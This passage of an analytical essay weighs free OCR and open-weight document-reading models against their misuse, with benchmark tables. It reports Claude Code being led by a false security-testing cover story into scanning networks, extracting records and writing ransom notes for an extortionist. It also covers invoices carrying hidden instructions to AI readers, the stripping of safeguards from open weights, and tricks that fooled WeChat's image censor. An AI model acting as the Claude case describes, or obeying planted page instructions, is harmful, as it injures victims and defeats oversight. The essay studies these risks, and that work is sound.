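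ICIJ's technology chief, Pierre Romera, gave a different account. He told Computer Weekly's *Pandora Papers* that Nuix was obviously "not a good fit" for a leak of that size, so the team turned to open-source tools. Both accounts could be true if the newsrooms used Nuix for part of the archive and Tesseract for the rest, but no source gives the split. Nuix also remained in use. According to GIJN's *How They Did It*, it processed more than 10 million documents for the Paradise Papers, while ICIJ's own account of that project credits a tool that used Tesseract.

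ICIJ had another way to read the Panama Papers, but Tesseract let it use 35 machines for eleven days and then switch them off, without negotiating a licence for each. The alternative, Nuix, was affordable only because its owners chose to give it to these particular customers, and they could have refused, as they presumably would if thieves asked for it.

ICIJ did the same type of work before and after it adopted Tesseract, but comparing the two periods can't show how much of the improvement came from Tesseract. By 2021, Romera said, his team could make a large leak searchable in about 15 days, where it had once needed months of troubleshooting. But between 2013 and 2021 ICIJ also hired programmers, rented cloud servers and replaced its search engine.

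### The same sum for stolen files

ICIJ's calculation applies to anyone who holds a large collection of documents, however they got it. In July 2022 the ransomware gang ALPHV, which locked organisations' computers and threatened to publish their files, opened a searchable database of more than 100,000 stolen documents. The gang advertised that its search would find text inside images, according to SecurityWeek's *ALPHV Ransomware Gang Creates Searchable Database With Victim Data*. Nobody has named the OCR engine the database used.

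The table uses ICIJ's speed and the same rent for that database and for the imaginary thief's forty thousand invoices. It assumes every file needs OCR, which overstates the work for a real archive.

| Collection | Files | On one machine | On 35 machines | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICIJ's scans | 3,000,000 | 347 days | 9.9 days | $5,417 |
| ALPHV's database | 100,000 | 11.6 days | 7.9 hours | $181 |
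| Forty thousand invoices | 40,000 | 4.6 days | 3.2 hours | $72 |

The gang could have processed its whole collection on one ordinary computer in under two weeks. A free engine would have saved it the few hundred dollars a commercial package cost, while it was demanding $2 million to $2.5 million from each victim. Free OCR was worth more to the journalists because they had less money and, unlike the gang, had to respect the vendor's terms.

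Searchable images make extortion worse. ALPHV wanted the customers and employees of the companies it attacked to look themselves up, find their own identity papers and press the companies to pay. OCR contributed to that harm, whichever engine the gang used.

### WeChat's image filter

WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, uses OCR to censor pictures. Users had long posted pictures of text, which a filter that checks only typed words can't read. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) describes how the filter behaves, which the researchers worked out without seeing its code. They posted images from an account registered abroad and checked after a minute whether an account with a mainland Chinese phone number could see them. Censored images usually disappeared within 5 to 30 seconds.

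The filter looks for combinations of keywords. The team tested 876 combinations that WeChat blocked in typed group chats, and 309 of them (35%) also triggered the image filter. Those 309 included criticism of officials and references to the Tiananmen Square protests, but also neutral mentions of government policy.

To learn which steps the software followed, the researchers made images that a particular kind of OCR would be unable to read. Many engines first convert a colour picture to shades of grey. One common formula is:

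grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

A person can easily read green letters on a grey background of matching shade, but the letters disappear when a program applies this formula. The team made 150 images this way, with blocked keywords in six colours, and all of them got past WeChat.

In a second test, the researchers targeted the step that converts grey to pure black and white. They put pale grey text on a white background and made the other side of the image black. A program that uses one brightness cut-off for the whole image then turns both the text and its background white. Tesseract.js, a version of Tesseract that runs in a web browser, failed to detect the text. WeChat still detected it, as did the OCR service that WeChat's owner, Tencent, sells to programmers.

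The colour test also distinguished WeChat from Tesseract.js, which weights the three colours slightly differently. Images made with the standard formula consistently fooled WeChat but not Tesseract.js. WeChat therefore probably didn't run an unmodified copy of Tesseract, although a company could change these early steps and keep the engine. Tencent's own service matched WeChat more closely, but not perfectly. When the researchers drew letters out of tiny squares or other letters, 48 of 50 images got past WeChat, while Tencent's service often read the larger ones.

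Tencent would have gained little from Tesseract because it had its own OCR, which it advertised as using deep learning, and could pay engineers to improve it. It could censor pictures because it owned the app. Anyone else with the same OCR could find forbidden words in a picture but could not hide it.

A small Chinese platform could more plausibly benefit from Tesseract. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their users post, so a start-up may need to filter text in images before it can afford an OCR team. Tesseract could read Chinese by 2009, and its licence allows use for censorship. But the start-up could also rent Tencent's service, and there is no known evidence of which option such companies choose. The main difference is that Tencent can cut off a customer and Tesseract's developers can't.

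Open code also helped the people studying the censor. Citizen Lab could read Tesseract.js's source, so it could check its method against a program whose workings it knew. From that check, the researchers learned that even a tiny error in the grey formula could make the trick fail, and therefore how closely they had to match WeChat's formula. They could have learned some of this from a closed engine by trial and error, but with less certainty.

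### Who benefits from free OCR

The most visible benefits come from uses like the Panama Papers. Those stories led Iceland's prime minister to resign and gave the public a searchable list of offshore companies and their owners. Mossack Fonseca, which denied wrongdoing, presumably saw the leak as theft. Tesseract works the same way on a leaked archive whether a reporter or a blackmailer is searching it, so releasing the software helped both.

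ICIJ has since released its document-search program, Datashare, which draws on Tesseract among other open-source tools. ICIJ's *‘We wouldn’t have been able to do Pandora Papers without it’* reports more than 20,000 downloads in four years, by historians, academics, public agencies and government watchdogs as well as journalists. Downloads are only a rough measure of benefit, because one may lead to an afternoon's use or to years of research, and ICIJ doesn't record who downloads the program or what they do with it. John Bassett, a doctoral student who works on the history of the Philippines, said it could matter to historians like him because they usually have to wait for a big institution to digitise a large stack of documents before they can search it.

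For libraries, the saving can be estimated from ICIJ's figures. If a local archive has scanned a million newspaper pages and each takes 10 seconds to read, the computing would cost about $1,800. In the years before Tesseract's release, outside firms charged 10 cents a page for raw OCR, or $100,000 for the same archive. Newspaper pages are long and hard to read, so the true computing cost might be several times higher, but most of the saving would remain.

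Public records published as scans also need OCR. Journalists in Argentina, for example, built a searchable collection that included all the country's official gazettes, though Cabra, who described it, didn't say which tools they used. Blind readers benefit too, because a screen reader, which speaks text aloud, can't read a scanned page until OCR has turned it into characters. The benefit is hard to count because people who use such software may never learn which OCR engine it contains.

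These benefits should get the same scrutiny as the harms. Some libraries would otherwise have bought FineReader, and some blind readers already had commercial software, so other programs would have read some of the pages that Tesseract did.

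## Tests of today's open document-reading models

Tesseract is no longer the strongest free software for reading scans. Most of the stronger options are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Some only transcribe pages, as Tesseract does. Others can also pick out fields and answer questions, so they do some of the interpreting too.

### How a vision-language model reads a page

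Such a model has three parts, as Li, Ma and colleagues explain in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small patch of the page. A projector converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes out the page piece by piece, basing each piece on the visual tokens and the text it has written so far.

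LightOnOCR-2, a small open model, is typical. According to *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026), it first shrinks a page until the longer side is at most 1,540 pixels. After encoding, it merges each square of four patches into one, which leaves the language model a quarter as many tokens to process. It then writes the page as a single stream in reading order, with tables in HTML, formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a placeholder for each picture. It needs no separate page-layout program, the part that HP left out of Tesseract.

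Tesseract's original engine matches the shapes of letters, and its current network reads one line at a time. A vision-language model can use the whole page as it writes each word, and it has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow one another. This lets it work out a smudged word from the sentence around it, but it can also write a likely word that isn't on the page.

### Page readers made from general-purpose models

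Many of the leading open OCR models are general-purpose models adapted for documents. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, made olmOCR 2 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes two rounds of training. The first trained the model on about 268,000 pages transcribed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second trained it on 2,186 synthetic pages, with software scoring each attempt using automatic checks. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the synthetic pages for about 12 cents each, or roughly $260 in all. On the institute's own benchmark, the original Qwen model scored 65.5 out of 100 and olmOCR 2 scored 82.4.

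Other developers combined parts from different models. LightOnOCR-2 joins the vision encoder of Mistral-Small-3.1 to a Qwen3 language model. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *PaddleOCR-VL* that Baidu's model of that name, which supports 109 languages, uses the company's small language model ERNIE-4.5-0.3B. DeepSeek-OCR uses DeepSeek's own 3-billion-parameter language model. Its successor, DeepSeek-OCR 2, appeared in January 2026, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 followed in May. In October, Alibaba published OvisOCR3. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) built it on the general-purpose Qwen3.5-0.8B, as they report in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*.

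When a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model, other people can turn it into a strong page reader without repeating the original training. HP released a single page reader, Tesseract, whereas people can build many from the models Alibaba has released.

Some of the specialised models are not general-purpose. LightOnOCR-2 takes no instructions, because its developers trained it only to transcribe the page it receives. It would serve a thief with a folder of invoices better than Tesseract, but he would still have to interpret the text and act on it. OvisOCR3 is harder to classify, because it follows instructions but only for tasks that involve reading images.

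### Scores on clean and difficult pages

The most widely used benchmark is OmniDocBench. According to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), version 1.6 contains 1,651 PDF pages of ten types. It compares a model's text, formulas and tables with correct versions, averages the three scores, and scores reading order separately.

The best small models now score above 96 out of 100 on OmniDocBench, so the benchmark hardly separates them. *FinixDoc* (2026), a paper on financial documents, points out that an earlier version, 1.5, mostly tested clean pages that began as digital files. PureDocBench is harder and includes each of its 1,475 pages in clean, degraded and real-world versions. In the table, the PureDocBench scores come from Xia and colleagues, and the OmniDocBench scores come from Xia and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026).

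| Model | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.83 | 79.48 | 68.51 |
| OvisOCR3 | 96.74 | 85.89 | 78.05 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.47 | 81.53 | 66.49 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.34 | 70.52 | 60.83 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.72 | 75.87 | 62.56 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.22 | 68.65 | 58.31 |

Models within two points of each other on OmniDocBench are up to 17 points apart on PureDocBench's clean pages, and all of them do worse on real-world captures. A score of 96 on OmniDocBench is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would read phone photographs of the papers in a filing cabinet.

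The Allen Institute's olmOCR-Bench has about 7,000 pass-or-fail tests covering 1,400 pages. According to *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026), the tests check, for example, whether a phrase appears in the output, whether one passage comes before another, and whether a table cell has the right neighbour. They avoid a problem with benchmarks that count differing characters, which can penalise a harmless formatting difference more than a number in the wrong column.

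Taghadouini and colleagues compiled olmOCR-Bench scores and measured speed on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics card. Their scores leave out the tests on page headers and footers, so olmOCR 2 scores a little lower here than in its developers' paper. The costs assume the card rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Overall score | Old scans only | Pages per second | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
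| LightOnOCR-2 | 83.2 | 42.2 | 5.71 | $97 |
| olmOCR 2 | 80.4 | 48.3 | 3.28 | $169 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 77.5 | 37.8 | 2.14 | $260 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 73.1 | 33.1 | 2.36 | $235 |

All four models fail more than half of the tests on old scans, so historians still have reason to check what they get.

olmOCR 2 almost certainly costs $165 per million pages, not per 10,000 pages as *The OLMOCR Project* states. At the measured speed, the stated price would mean paying about $195 an hour for one card. The lower price also fits the claim in Allen Institute for AI's *olmocr*, the project's software page, that it converts a million pages for less than $200.

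ICIJ's Tesseract servers cost about $1,800 per million pages at the rate estimated for the Panama Papers. Tesseract would be cheaper to run on today's computers, but for bulk work it no longer has a clear price advantage over models that read much better. It still runs on almost any machine, whereas olmOCR needs a graphics card. That matters to anyone who wants OCR to run unnoticed on other people's computers, as TesseractStealer's developers did.

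In 2006, anyone with $150 could buy a better document reader than Tesseract. Today, commercial models don't always read better than open ones. *The OLMOCR Project* reports that GPT-4.1 costs 37 times as much as olmOCR 2 but scores lower, at 71.0 to 82.3. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a small open model from Xia and colleagues also beat Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro, by 88.8 to 86.4, on MDPBench, a test of documents in 17 languages. Xia and colleagues were testing their own model, and other developers may well report different winners.

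### Tesseract and the new models on the same pages

None of these rankings includes Tesseract, which outputs text and its positions but doesn't rebuild tables and formulas. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside newer systems in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. They used 175 mostly typewritten pages from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship, scanned from microfilm in pure black and white with heavy noise. Because the archive is sensitive, they included only systems that run locally, without sending pages to an outside company, and a thief with stolen documents would also prefer such systems.

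| System | Median character errors | Median word errors | Mean character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, general-purpose | 2.01% | 5.54% | 9.19% |
| Hunyuan-OCR, specialised | 4.07% | 13.80% | 12.46% |
| docTR, traditional | 5.74% | 25.15% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | 11.86% | 29.63% | 20.92% |

If errors were independent, Tesseract would read a ten-digit number correctly about 28% of the time on a typical page here, and Qwen 3.6 about 82%. The 2007 version of Tesseract reached 82% on the much cleaner Nevada pages. Qwen's true figure for numbers is probably lower, because context helps little with names and dates, as Gardella and colleagues note, and even less with account numbers.

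Qwen's mean error rate is more than four times its median because it read most pages very well but failed badly on a few. On those pages it sometimes skipped large parts of the text or repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space. Someone who checked only a handful of pages could easily miss these failures.

### Extracting fields and answering questions

A model that reads a page correctly may still put the wrong number under "amount due". Xia and colleagues tested OvisOCR3 for this kind of error. It correctly answered 181 (90.5%) of the 200 field-extraction questions in OCRBench, a general test of reading ability. On the team's own collection of 644 business documents, it scored 77.73 on a measure of how closely each extracted value resembles the correct one. This measure gives partial credit for an almost correct account number, even though a payment made with that number would not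 reach the right account.

OvisOCR3 also got 90% of OCRBench's 200 document questions right. It scored only 34.6 out of 100 on the English calculation questions in OCRBench v2, a harder test. Anyone using it to find the largest debtors would do better to extract the amounts and add them up in a spreadsheet.

Longer documents cause other difficulties, such as tables that continue on the next page. In another of Xia and colleagues' own tests, with 890 pairs of consecutive pages, OvisOCR3 found 98% of the tables that continued, while MinerU2.5-Pro, which did nearly as well on OmniDocBench, found 43%.

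*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering on reports, papers and manuals of up to 50 pages. Four models from Google and OpenAI answered 65.6% of the questions correctly on average when given the whole document as page images. When given only the pages that contained the answer, they averaged 65.9%, so finding the right page was not the main difficulty. All four models are closed, so these results show how hard the questions are but don't measure how well an open model would do.

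The same study suggests that OCR engines are still useful. Working from text that a separate OCR program had extracted from the whole document, the models answered only 57.1% of the questions correctly, but this method cost about half as much as sending images. On roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions, only one of the two methods gave the right answer. A user could likewise pass Tesseract's output to an open language model, so the old component can now be part of a system that also interprets documents.

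There is much less evidence about how well these models act on documents. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes ParseBench, a benchmark for AI agents that work with documents, but it scores the text an agent would receive, not what the agent does with it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), the PureDocBench paper, warns that its scores "do not establish downstream QA or agent performance". The closest evidence on an open model comes from Zhang and colleagues' CAPTCHA experiment, in which Qwen3.5-9B usually failed to submit an answer until the team trained it to. Solving a CAPTCHA takes many fewer steps than carrying out a fraud that involves weeks of correspondence.

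### Fluent mistakes and hidden instructions

Tesseract's misreadings often look wrong, while mistakes by vision-language models can look like normal text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this by scrambling the inner letters of some words, so that "problem" might become "prbolem", and printing the result clearly on a page. Qwen3.5-4B changed 27% of the scrambled words back to the original and olmOCR 2 changed 59%, while Tesseract changed none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also changed none, so a model can have a strong command of language and still transcribe faithfully.

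Silent correction may suit someone who only wants to search an archive, but it could ruin a transcript for a court or change an unusual surname into a common one.

Models can also invent whole passages. Developers can reduce the computing needed by representing a page with fewer visual tokens. The largest version of PaddleOCR-VL uses 2,561, according to *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026), while *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) reports recovering more than ten text tokens for each visual token. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the model copied an image containing 2,500 text tokens almost perfectly. When researchers increased the text to 3,000 tokens, the model invented the opening half-sentence, and at 3,500 it invented the entire output, repeating the phrase "The first time in the past".

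Models also tend to produce text when they should leave the output empty. An early olmOCR model did this for blank pages because a bug had left them out of its training. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug, but the benchmark score stayed the same, so the score had never reflected the fault. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found a similar problem with unfamiliar writing systems. On average, the open models it tested responded with text in a wrong script 68.4% of the time and with nothing 6% of the time.

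Narrower engines seem less prone to inventing text. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) reports that its engine, which has at most 34.5 million parameters, invented no text in 93.2% of test cases, compared with between 72.6% and 85% for four much larger general models. The engine's developers chose the test material, but the result agrees with Lee's finding about traditional OCR. A user could also run Tesseract and check the places where it disagrees with the model, though poor scans would produce a great many disagreements.

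Models that follow instructions have another weakness. They receive the user's request and the page's contents through the same channel, so they may follow instructions on the page as if the user had written them. For example, an invoice could include a line of tiny print telling AI systems to leave the invoice out of their list. Tesseract would only copy the line into a text file, although a language model that later read the file might still follow it. A dishonest supplier could use this trick against a company's accounts department, and a company could plant such lines in its own files to confuse thieves. None of the benchmarks described here measures how often open models follow such instructions.

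### The stolen invoices, step by step

The table shows how much work each kind of software would save the thief on his forty thousand invoices. It assumes that he already has the folder and runs everything on machines he controls.

| Step | Human labour left with Tesseract | Human labour left with an open general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the documents | All of it | All of it |
| Reading | Preparing poor images, correcting misread words | Comparing a sample of the output with the pages |
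| Interpreting | Writing rules for each layout, or reading the text | Writing instructions, checking a sample of the fields |
| Acting | Writing and sending letters, answering replies, collecting the money | Connecting an email account, supervising, collecting the money |

Reading the folder is cheap with either Tesseract or a current open model. Renting computers to run Tesseract would cost about $72 at ICIJ's speed. *The OLMOCR Project* also lists Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general-purpose model, at what is presumably $234 per million pages, or about $9 for the folder. The $63 saving would not lead anyone to commit a crime. The current models' better accuracy matters more, especially for tables and badly photographed pages.

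The general-purpose model saves the most work in interpreting the text. If a clerk took one minute to find the customer, address, amount and due date on each invoice, forty thousand invoices would take 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Software could avoid much of that labour before these models existed, because invoices from a single company usually share a layout and a programmer could write one set of rules to pull the four fields out of Tesseract's text. The model helps more when the material is mixed, such as invoices from hundreds of suppliers alongside contracts and letters, or when the thief can't program.

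The results would still contain many errors. If the model got each field right 90.5% of the time, as OvisOCR3 did on OCRBench, and errors were independent, all four fields would be right on 67% of the invoices. About 13,000 records would have at least one mistake, and nothing in the output would reliably show which ones.

Tesseract does not help with the last step. Mail-merge software, which has existed for decades, could fill in a standard letter for each customer. A general-purpose model could also vary the letters and draft answers to customers who wrote back, unless its safeguards made it refuse. The thief would still need a bank account to receive the money and a way to withdraw it without being caught.

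Mistakes would also hurt the thief less than they would hurt honest users. An accounts department using the same model to pay its bills would have to find the 13,000 faulty records before sending any money. The thief could send his letters without correcting them and lose little on the ones that went astray, unless a puzzled customer rang the company.

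## Evidence on misuse of general-purpose models

The estimate of what an open model would save the invoice thief assumed that the model would do what he asked. Companies that host a model on their own computers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people with enough skill can remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with it.

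HP's open-source release of Tesseract did not free criminals from any supervision, because neither Tesseract nor the commercial programs it competed with ever had safeguards. By contrast, a company that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model gives people the model's capabilities and can no longer supervise how they use them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share this weakness. Researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The objection is fair for such services, but the company running one can inspect the examples, close the account and repair the model.

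Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data to make it safer, because nobody can extract knowledge that the model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made a model over ten times as resistant to later learning about biological hazards as safeguards added after training did. This method can do little to prevent document crime, which uses skills that an accounts department also needs from a model, such as finding an account number on an invoice or writing a polite letter.

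### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model, first so that it almost never refused and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

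The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good equipment and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

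The team compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat.

The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and below it on the rest. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

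The hacking training achieved very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many tries when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably be detected doing so on a live system. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

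According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and it then published the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked outsiders to review the method. One of them, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believed the company had at least partly addressed each of the six most urgent.

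The comparison with other open models probably makes the release look riskier than it was, because the team retrained only gpt-oss. DeepSeek's model might have improved just as much with the same retraining. But the team may not have reached the limit of what gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they acknowledge that a better set-up might have improved the model's performance.

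The study supports OpenAI's claim about biology and hacking in mid-2025. But none of its tests involved sorting stolen records or writing to a victim, so it provides little evidence about document fraud, which requires much less specialist knowledge.

### Newer and stronger open models

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a much stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the model did on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

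Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

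On a separate test of writing code to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading closed models achieved it on about half of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, but the institutes do not report retraining Kimi K3, so a skilled attacker might get more out of it than they did. Their result is still more relevant to the invoice thief than OpenAI's biology tests, because breaking into a company network is one way to get the invoices, and an open model that can do part of the break-in helps in a way that OCR cannot.

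Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws identified in 269 open-source projects, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

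Two weeks is enough to warn some software maintainers, but probably not enough for every user to install the fixes. The research group Epoch AI reports on its findings page *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 later turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Criminals with stolen records

These tests measure what models can do under controlled conditions. Incident reports describe actual criminal use, including a case in which a closed model helped a criminal with all four steps of a document crime.

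Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped break into networks and collected passwords. It then extracted and organised bank details, patient information and other personal records from the stolen files.

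Claude also analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted exact financial figures and staff numbers, and threats that drew on the regulations in the victim's industry. The demands, payable in Bitcoin, were mostly between $75,000 and $500,000. The extortionist threatened to publish what Claude had found instead of locking the victims' computers, as ransomware gangs usually do.

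A person still chose the goals and wrote Claude's standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid a ransom. The ransom notes and analyses it published are its own simulations, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the originals, but even demands based on misread financial accounts could frighten a hospital.

In another case, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to analyse the files that information stealers send back from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories and built a profile of the person's habits. Unlike TesseractStealer's fixed list of phrases, Claude could help decide which victims were worth pursuing.

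The table includes two further cases from the same report that involved no stolen archive but show models helping with the last step.

| Case | Model | Open or closed | Steps the model helped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Claude | Closed | All four |
| Profiles of stealer victims | Claude | Closed | Reading, interpreting |
| Shop selling stolen card details | Claude | Closed | Acting: improving the software that checked the cards |
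| Bot for romance scams, with over 10,000 monthly users | Claude and others | Claude closed, others not named | Acting: writing messages to victims |

Anthropic says the extortion campaign would have been harder and slower for one person without AI. That is plausible, but gangs such as ALPHV were already extorting companies with stolen files in 2022. Claude probably helped mainly by doing work that a lone criminal would otherwise have needed accomplices to do.

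Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the extortion. Its staff found the operation through what the company calls ad hoc threat hunting, rather than an automatic alarm. They then banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and sent technical details to other organisations. Supervision can also be slow, as when a Chinese group used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. But in another case, before a North Korean group had sent any requests, automatic checks banned two of its four accounts, and the group abandoned the other two.

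If the extortionist had run an open model on a private server, the model's developer would have had no accounts to search or ban. The victims would still have received the ransom notes, but investigators might never have learned that a model wrote them.

### Why counting incidents doesn't settle the matter

All four cases come from a company that could see its own customers' activity. Counts of published incidents therefore overstate the misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

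Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 1,000 times and private copies of open models 1,000 times. If investigators discover 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the private ones, they will publish 200 reports about hosted models and ten about open ones, though the misuse was equal. If they discover only 0.1% of private cases, the same ten reports would represent 10,000 cases. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so the reports can't show which kind of model criminals misuse more.

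Banning users makes the count of reported misuse even harder to interpret. The count would fall whether a banned criminal gave up or switched to an open model, where their misuse would go unrecorded.

Investigators can detect some misuse of open models because the outputs circulate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence of serious harm from open release, but only for image generators. For text models, they point to thousands of versions that people have retrained to disable safeguards. These show that unsafe versions are easy to find, but not how many of their users intend harm.

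Sorting through stolen documents leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find. If a thief sorts forty thousand invoices on his own computer, only he sees the resulting list. Attackers would normally keep a large language model on their own side, as SpyAgent's operators did with OCR, so investigators would not find it on a victim's machine.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) suggests that developers of open models study abuse of similar hosted models to learn what misuse of their own may be going unseen. Anthropic likewise believes that its cases probably reflect behaviour across all leading models. On that view, the extortion case is good evidence of what private users of open models may attempt, but not of how often they attempt it.

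### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are only months behind closed models. If they were many years behind, a criminal who wanted to analyse stolen records would have to use a hosted model and risk being caught. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

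Other estimates depend on the ability tested. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking ability.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
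|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Scores of earlier closed models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, but the evidence is mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from the previous December and similar in hacking to one from February. AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk.

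AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get the same ability without supervision. This works only for new abilities. Small open models can already pick out the fields on an invoice, so defenders have no preparation time left for much of the thief's work.

An open model may now be capable enough for the extortion campaign too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, three months after it reported the extortionist. So by mid-2026 an open model could match, on one simulated attack, a newer version of Claude than any the extortionist could have used. AISI did not test ransom demands or the analysis of stolen accounts.

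Free OCR was much further behind commercial software than open models are behind closed ones, but this hardly affected misuse, because a criminal could buy the better program and use it unobserved. Providers of the better general-purpose models usually monitor how they are used. An open model can therefore add to the risk of misuse even if it is weaker than the closed ones, as long as it is good enough for the crime.

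How much a single release adds to misuse risk also depends on the open models criminals already have. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added little, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

### Which attackers gain most

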